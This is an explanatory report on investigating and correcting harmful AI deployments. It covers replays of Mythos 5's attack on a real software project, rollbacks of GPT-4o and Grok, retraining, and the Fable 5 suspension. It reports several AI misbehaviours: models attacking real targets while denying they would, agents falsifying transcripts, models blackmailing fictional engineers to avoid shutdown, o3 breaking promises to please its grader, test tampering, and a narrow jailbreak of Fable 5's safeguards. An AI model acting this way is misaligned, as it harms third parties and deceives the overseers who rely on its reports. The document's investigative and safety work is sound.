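So ignorance does not explain the attack. A plain prohibition worked much better than information, which suggests that missing instructions were part of the cause, but it still failed in three of 25 runs, which is too often to rely on a prohibition alone. The prohibition was in the summary, and one in the model's original instructions might have worked better. Just as important, Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions. A developer that questioned the model to find out whether it was safe would have got the right answers from a model that was about to attack.

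Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same test on other models. Of the seven models tested in total, six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they stated that this would harm real people. These included two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The seventh, the more recent Opus 5.5, never attacked in these replays. The investigators think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. How many models showed a gap between what they said and what they did depends partly on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

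Anthropic's own inquiry agreed that the incident was serious and found what Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) calls "severe overreach and dishonesty". Both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they noticed the test. A developer replacing a faulty model with a newer one needs to know which it was, because only better training would carry over to ordinary work. Newer models are also not always better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two of its predecessors.

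### What a replay can establish

Investigators can rerun a stored model with one fact changed and nearly everything else held constant, which no inquiry into a company can do. An investigator looking into a bribe can ask the sales manager whether a clear warning from the legal department would have prevented it, but the manager has an imperfect memory, a lawyer and a strong reason to say yes. The investigator can't return the manager to that week, unaware of what followed, and send the warning, let alone repeat this 25 times and count how often the bribe is still paid.

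They can also learn whether an outcome was typical. In one of the four intrusions that Anthropic investigated, a research model stopped its attack once it identified the systems as real, which might earn a human employee credit for good judgement. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs.

Replays can also distinguish between incidents that look alike. In another of the four incidents, an older model called Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. In replays of a Mythos 5 intrusion separate from the one at AISI, the model continued despite most such changes and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Clear instructions about permitted targets might therefore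 help a lot with Opus 4.7 but would be a weak remedy for Mythos 5.

The main limit of a replay is that the model may recognise it, which can distort the result in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, as Opus 5.5 perhaps did. A model that concludes its targets are fictional may attack more freely than it would in reality. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 intrusion, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. They still advise evaluators to count bad conduct in simulations as important evidence, partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even when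 they are doing real work.

A replay shows what changes a model's conduct in conditions close to those of one incident, but not how training produced that conduct. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. A small number of runs also gives only a rough estimate of how often the conduct occurs, since three attacks in 25 runs could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

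Finally, investigators need to be able to run the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI encrypted the research model's weights and blocked even its own researchers from accessing them. This was prudent containment, but it meant METR could only read what the model had done, not test what it would have done under other conditions. Developers should secure the weights in a way that still lets authorised investigators run the model in isolation.

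### Who should investigate

The developer has to take the first steps, because they must happen within hours and it has the logs, the weights and the people who understand them. But it also has a financial interest in what the investigation finds, since blaming a badly configured test costs it less than blaming a model it sells.

A company's early explanation can be wrong even when it is made public, as Anthropic's was. On 30 July Anthropic described its first three intrusions as closer to operational failures, and wrote that its models had apparently believed the targets were part of a simulation. After the replays and a closer reading, it withdrew the claim about what the models believed. It concluded that Mythos 5 had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that Anthropic should not have inferred what a model believed from what the model wrote. If Anthropic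 had stopped at its first account, the obvious remedy would have been to seal the test environment and leave the model unchanged.

Outside investigators are less likely to settle for a convenient answer, but they depend on what the company lets them see. METR and Redwood Research had six days on OpenAI's premises and worked from seven agreed questions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it. OpenAI also gave them more data when they asked, about 1,300 transcripts in all.

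That was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had misled them. The transcripts had problems too, because agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, though only in small and obvious ways.

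METR's researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. They write that this influenced some of their judgements in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A corporate monitor is in a stronger position, because prosecutors can require a company to accept one. A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent inquiry on very restrictive terms. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that legislators should consider requiring such access for serious incidents.

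METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers who can run the models and analyse training data to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its four intrusions partly meets this proposal. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

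Being a public body does not make an investigator independent either. AISI was examining an incident in its own test, which it had set up badly. It handled this conflict of interest fairly well. It shared unredacted transcripts with Anthropic while each wrote its own analysis, and gave them to METR for a third analysis. AISI had reason to be lenient towards the test and Anthropic towards the model, so the points on which they agree deserve more trust than either account alone.

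In the opening case, it would be reasonable for the developer to contain the harm and look for the cause immediately, and for an outsider to check the developer's explanation before the agent gets its old permissions back. The outsider should be able to run the stored model and examine the logistics firm's instructions and permissions as well as the developer's training. Otherwise, each company will be inclined to blame the other's part.

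## Replacing the faulty version: rollback and retraining

If a recent update caused the logistics firm's agent to delete records, the developer can restore the old version. If every earlier version would have done the same, the developer has to retrain the agent to remove the fault. Rollback is quicker than retraining, and its results are easier to predict because people have already used the old version.

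### What a rollback puts back

The parts of an AI system can change separately, so "the previous version" can mean several things.

| Part put back | In the opening case | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Last month's model replaces this month's | Careless instructions or permissions |
| Instructions | The firm restores its earlier wording | A tendency in the model that the new wording exposed |
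| Tools and permissions | The agent loses a password it recently gained | The same tendency, with other tools |
| Safeguards | The firm restores an approval step that somebody removed | Whatever makes the agent attempt the deletions |

A rollback works if the fault arrived with a change that the developer can identify, the version before that change doesn't have the fault, and the developer controls the copies in use. The developer doesn't have to know why the change caused the fault. If the deletions began the day after an update, and the older version doesn't delete the supplier's orders in a replay test, it makes sense to restore that version while the developer keeps looking for the cause.

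An earlier version may have the same fault. In *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to dangerous models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a model that hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. The developer in their scenario shuts it down and won't replace it with any earlier model until it has checked whether that one would do the same. AISI's replays support this caution, since most of the other models tested shared Mythos 5's fault.

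Replacing a faulty model is also less reliable when the developer doesn't control every copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their plan because its measures are "largely unenforceable" for such models. A developer can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the faulty one can keep running it. A partner company that holds the weights may also keep running it, unless its contract forbids this.

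### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's rollback of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, largely met these conditions. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that besides flattering people, the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

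OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

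Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and most of the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because such trials judge a model partly by the same kind of clicks that had helped to train this one. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section on it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

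OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it made a quick partial fix by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). The faulty version had been in use for about five days.

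OpenAI was still working out the cause when it published its account on 2 May. Fortune reported a rival explanation from a hacker, who blamed the wording of the earlier system prompt and claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback. Comparing the two prompts provides only weak evidence, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency measure. But restoring both the old model and a safe prompt would have worked under either explanation.

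OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. It said that it would:

- block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the numbers look good;
- test for sycophancy before release;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

These promises probably matter more than the rollback for preventing a repeat, because the same training and checks could have produced another flattering model. The restored version may have had the same fault too. OpenAI called it "more balanced" but said staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company has since retired GPT-4o.

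### Grok and its instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". An update on the night of 7 July had accidentally revived old instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. These led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it answered, even extremist ones, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot's replies. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

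While OpenAI had replaced the model, xAI attributed its problem to the model's instructions. In its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk was less sure, writing in a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

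The instruction and the weights could both be at fault, because an instruction can bring out a tendency that the weights already contain. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction very similar to xAI's on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It told the model not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of the post. Versions trained on insecure code, under a training prompt that told them to be evil, often gave harmful answers when given this instruction. The ordinary GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not. A developer in xAI's position could run the suspect instruction on several models, and if only one misbehaves, deleting the instruction is not enough.

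xAI had already reversed a bad instruction that February. Someone at the company had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, as Fortune (2025) reported. Users noticed because xAI let them read the system prompt, and the company removed the line at once. This was about as cheap and fast as a rollback can be, but it did not stop another bad instruction from reaching the public five months later.

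### The price of going back

A rollback removes an update's improvements, which may include security fixes, along with its faults. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were more susceptible than later models to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. In tests, the Claude 4 models also sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Going back to one of them to escape a fault in a newer model would bring back these weaknesses. The developer could add the newer fixes to the old model, but the result would be a version that nobody had used before.

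A rollback will also break any product that relies on a function found only in the newer version. It is still milder than a shutdown, because customers keep a working model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting a model down can break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths. They advise developers to arrange fallbacks in advance for customers whose work is critical to safety. They also recommend exceptions to contractual service guarantees, so that developers don't feel pressure to put a dangerous model back into use.

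### Retraining and the grader

Retraining is the closest thing to reforming an offender. The obvious method is to put the model through situations like the incident and penalise it whenever it misbehaves. The model could learn from this to leave other companies' records alone, or it could learn only that the grader, the automated process that scores it, checks for deletions. As long as the grader catches every deletion, the model scores the same either way, so the training doesn't favour the right lesson. Corporate supervisors face a similar problem with cosmetic compliance, where a company satisfies the inspector but doesn't change what it does when nobody is inspecting.

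*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell such models apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed its grader wanted and measured whether its behaviour changed too. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

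They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

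Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

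Each figure comes from about 300 runs. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result, as did trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On the style choices, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to whatever it had read.

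Learning to cheat seems to have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned during training to tamper with the tests that scored its code. On one question of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted this version's choices by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

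The 9% may be the most worrying figure for a developer, because someone who tested the late version only where it expected honesty to be rewarded would think it fairly trustworthy. Still, the evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also did not test whether penalising a misbehaving model teaches it to game the penalty. They expect this to happen with capable models of this kind, but their experiment does not measure how often it would.

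A simple simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how training can have such side effects. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads when it is correlated with reproductive success, but replaces reproductive success with reward. A trait that tended to accompany well-rewarded actions became more common, even though the reward did not depend on it. By the same logic, if concealing misconduct helps a model score well in training, penalising the misconduct could make concealment more common.

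### Does the correction carry over and last?

To reduce blackmail by Anthropic's models, Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on about 10,000 close copies of the test scenarios, in which the assistant always behaved well. Misconduct in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained why the conduct was right, it fell to about 3%. But training on close copies did not improve the model's results in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

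Kutasov and colleagues found that a less direct approach worked better. They trained the model to give thoughtful advice to *users* facing ethical dilemmas, which matched the best results from the close copies with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model also did better in a broad audit. For the opening case, this suggests teaching the agent why it should respect other people's property and keeping deletion scenarios mainly for testing.

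Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report the most encouraging results. At OpenAI, they replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly worse on three, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Even when the new conversations were only about health, the model cheated less on impossible coding tasks. Its score for avoiding such cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large gain but still a poor score. A model that was good at recognising tests and pleasing graders might also do well on many of these tests, so the results do not settle Højmark and colleagues' worry.

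Evidence on whether corrections last is mixed. Anthropic's improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but that was an easy test because the training rewarded harmless behaviour. In a harder test, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model to give bad medical advice, and it kept more of its good conduct than the comparison model did. But *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites research in which later training for capabilities erased some corrections and a small share of conflicting examples erased others. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), even harmless later training eroded a correction. The erosion was slower when the model had received related training at an earlier stage, though this comparison rests on a single run.

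A corrected model can appear to relapse when further training would have made the uncorrected model worse too. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports on models that had learned to be less swayed by cues in their prompts. After some harmless further training, the corrected versions of one model, Gemma, lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the uncorrected model had also become easier to sway, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the remaining loss from chance.

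Retraining can also hide a fault. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. After they trained it further on 10,000 examples of good conduct, it gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. But when they asked for answers in a format resembling computer code, 0.41% were harmful, about ten times the rate without the format. That rate is low, but an agent that thousands of businesses use every day would have many chances to give a harmful answer.

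### Showing that the replacement is better

A replacement should do better than the old version in a replay of the incident, but success there is weak evidence if the developer trained it on similar scenarios. It should also do better on scenarios absent from its training, including some that resemble the conditions in which it learned the fault. The developer should repeat these tests after each later update.

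Testers should look for new faults as well as the old one. After Anthropic had largely trained the blackmail away, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues searched for other misconduct in models from several companies (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). They found models helping to conceal fraud and secretly altering research code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the code in 11 of 20 runs of one scenario.

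Twenty runs can show that a fault exists, but not that it is gone. A model that misbehaves 14% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 20 runs without misbehaving. To be equally confident that the rate is below the 0.41% that Dubiński and colleagues found, a tester would need about 730 clean runs.

Even then, the model may behave well because it recognises the tests, which may be partly why some newer Claude models did better in the replays. Højmark and colleagues' method can help. If the replacement starts deleting records once invented documents convince it that its grader rewards finishing at any cost, the retraining has failed. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence of success, because the documents may not have convinced it.

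O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a corrected model returns to service, ideally with outsiders involved. The outsiders should keep some of their scenarios secret from the developer, so that it can't train the replacement to pass them.

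## Restricting what the system can do and who can use it

Testing a retrained agent may take weeks, and the businesses that use the old one still have stock records to reconcile. In the meantime, the developer can keep the old agent running but restrict it. A well-chosen restriction stops the harm and lets the agent keep doing most of its useful work.

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues sorted the options into five classes of "deployment correction": limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities and uses, plus shutdown. They intended developers to combine them, for example by letting outside auditors use the full model while everyone else gets a reduced one.

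Providers can already impose many of these restrictions with tools they sell. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider runs commercially. The rating doesn't measure whether the technology would withstand an attack. Ansari expects these controls to hold only where the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium skill. None of the twenty would be adequate against a capable state that was running the model itself.

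### From one user to everyone

The table divides the 2023 classes more finely and runs roughly from narrow to broad.

| What the developer limits | In the opening case | Cause of harm it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Particular users | Suspend the logistics firm's account | A customer who misuses the agent or sets it up carelessly |
| Rate of use | Allow 20 database changes an hour | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass messaging |
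| Tools and permissions | Withdraw the password to the supplier's database | More access than the job requires |
| Functions | Block any command that looks like a mass deletion | An ability that is dangerous in many hands |
| Uses | Forbid work on other companies' records | A model that is reliable enough for some jobs but not others |
| Places | Withdraw the agent from one country | A danger or legal duty tied to a territory |
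| Everyone's access | Suspend the agent at every business | An unknown cause, or a fault that nothing narrower contains |

A developer can bar particular users with a blocklist, or admit only those on an allowlist. It can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but not the users of a customer's app unless the customer shares their details. A banned user may return under another name or take over someone else's account. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company considers keeping its model available to trusted customers during an attack, but shuts them out too because the attackers could hack their accounts. Choosing users carefully also doesn't fix a fault in the model. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by AISI, a highly reputable user.

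Rate limits suit harms that take many requests to cause. In another scenario, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour, and opposition forces use agents built on its model to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the culprits. Attackers can get round such a limit by spreading their requests over many accounts. A rate limit might not have helped the supplier in the opening case, since an agent can delete months of orders with one command.

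Limits on tools work differently from other limits on use, although O'Brien and colleagues treat them as one kind of use limit. Software can block a command when the agent issues it, whereas enforcing a ban on a use requires knowing what the customer is doing. Tool limits are therefore usually the better choice for agents. They can still fail if the agent finds another route, as OpenAI's agents did after the first repair. They also block legitimate work that needs the tool, so an agent that can't delete anything can't remove duplicate records.

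A developer can limit a function inside the model or outside it. Training a model to decline certain requests doesn't necessarily remove its ability to fulfill them. Customers may also undo that training if the developer lets them fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes restraints inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive. The most important outside control is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Classifiers block some harmless exchanges and miss some dangerous ones, partly because a request to find the flaws in a program reads much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

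Bans on particular uses, such as a rule against putting the model in self-driving cars, depend mostly on contracts and on customers telling the truth. A developer can enforce them more firmly by selling a narrower model trained for one job.

Limits based on location are easy to evade. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, points out that a user can fake a location with a commercial VPN, which routes internet traffic through another country. A permitted user can also forward the model's answers to someone abroad. The limits also shut out honest people in excluded countries.

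Suspending access for all users works whatever caused the harm, as long as the developer controls every copy of the system. It is also the hardest restriction for a successful company to accept. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on them. They recommend that some restrictions be automatic where a failure would spread quickly, and that staff be able to act when the automatic triggers miss something.

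### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered a limit on users that led to a suspension for everyone. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

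Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic classes this as a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a specific behaviour. It knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

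*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter on 12 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted the release of either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for all of them. Its other models stayed available.

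Checking passports when people opened accounts would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that people also reach a model indirectly, through sales or coding software that sends requests to it. So an American business could have given a foreign employee access without realizing it.

The government issued the order because it feared misuse, not because harm had been proven. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. A government doesn't have to wait for a cyberattack to act, but a preventive order needs a good estimate of how likely and how serious the misuse would be. Anthropic and the government disagreed about that estimate.

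David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises him as saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit.

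Those are Anthropic's own tests, but some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that a group of security leaders wrote to Lutnick that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses. If they were right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could switch to another model, but considerably hindered defenders. Officials may have feared that someone would extend the technique to something worse, which Anthropic's tests could not rule out. Still, on the public evidence, withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, looks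 disproportionate. The order would be easier to defend if Anthropic did refuse a request for a narrower fix.

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether his department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts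 could be true, since a strong safeguard can still have a flaw, but together they make a published explanation more necessary.

Lawyers also doubted that the order was valid. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model, so it is "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the technology. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal authority plausible but wanted Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government was going to switch models on and off.

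On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to organisations on an approved list and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed barred, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That order is reasonable if the danger depends mainly on who uses the model, because vetted defenders need fewer filters than anonymous customers. But defenders whom officials haven't approved get no access, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

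The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a narrower restriction. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Within days, some users said Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, although the classifier may not have been the reason. Security experts had already warned Axios that developers who fear punishment may do more lasting damage by removing abilities that defenders rely on.

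Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic therefore learned the conditions for keeping its models in service. During the suspension, however, the public had not seen any conditions for ending it.

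A common scale for jailbreaks might make the next decision less arbitrary. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Such scores could help a government choose between demanding a new filter and suspending a model, though the companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide how the scale works.

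### Wells Fargo's growth limit

The bank Wells Fargo took more than seven years to end a restriction on its growth, even though it knew from the start what it had to do. Its employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge, among other abuses. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve (2018), the US central bank, ordered it to stop growing until it had improved its governance and controls. The bank also agreed to replace four directors within the year. In *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, Campbell and Rocha put the limit at $1.95 trillion of assets, the bank's size at the end of 2017, and call the measure unprecedented.

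The limit applied to the bank's average assets over two quarters. The bank could keep its branches and products and accept new customers, but once it reached the limit, it could expand one business only by shrinking another. Delay would cost the bank more as competitors grew.

According to a Federal Reserve order, the bank had to adopt governance and risk management plans that its supervisors accepted, carry them out, and complete an independent review of the improvements before the cap could be lifted. The 2018 order required the review by 30 September that year. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025.

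The delay was partly due to the cap's terms. The cap had no end date, and the bank couldn't get it lifted just by commissioning a review, because its supervisors had to be satisfied with the result. They also did their own assessment of the required changes, which spanned the whole firm. Outsiders can't tell which of these steps took so long, because bank supervision is largely confidential. The analyst Karen Petrou told Campbell and Rocha that calls for more information would probably go unanswered.

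The cap's contribution to the repair is also hard to measure. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The cap was part of that supervision, but we can't observe how the bank would have changed without it. The bank operated under the cap for seven years, which suggests that the pressure was bearable.

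The Federal Reserve kept the rest of the 2018 order in place until March 2026, when the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that its new risk program was effective (Federal Reserve, 2026). During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve had also amended the cap to exclude loans from a government program for businesses, but required the bank to pass on agreed proceeds from them to the Treasury or to a non-profit that helped small businesses. This let the lending continue without rewarding the bank.

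A regulator could similarly cap the total use of a developer's agents until the developer passed an exit test by producing the evidence required to lift the cap. This would suit a developer whose methods of testing and releasing models were at fault. The cap would have to cover new models too, or the developer could use them to keep growing. It would not prevent deletions tonight, because every existing customer would still have the agent.

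### Rite Aid's facial recognition ban

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid received a fixed-term ban on using facial recognition, which would end whether or not the company had improved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, alleged that Rite Aid used the technology from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow innocent customers, search them, order them out or call the police. False matches were more likely at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The FTC said that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it, or asked its suppliers whether they had.

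Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without admitting or denying most of this. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company and any successor from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores or online for five years, "whether directly or through an intermediary" such as a contractor. The order also requires Rite Aid to delete the images and any models derived from them. It exempts systems that identify consenting employees and those that medical staff use only for treatment.

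The company may use other biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, only if it assesses the risks before starting and at least once a year afterwards. The assessment must consider whether any accuracy tests were done under conditions similar to those in which the system would run. The FTC's requirements would also apply to facial recognition after the ban, but the company cannot shorten the ban by meeting them.

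The ban probably changed nothing in the stores when it began. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, according to Healthcare Finance News. The company also described the project as a pilot in a limited number of stores. The ban served mainly to keep the company from using the technology again.

The five years began after the ban was announced. A federal court entered its order on 26 February 2024 and the FTC issued its own on 5 March, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, so the ban should last until early 2029. The FTC's case page still describes the ban as current, but it has almost nothing left to restrict. Rite Aid closed all its stores after a second bankruptcy, as Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy* reports, and a plan to liquidate the company took effect on 31 December 2025, according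 to ElevenFlo.

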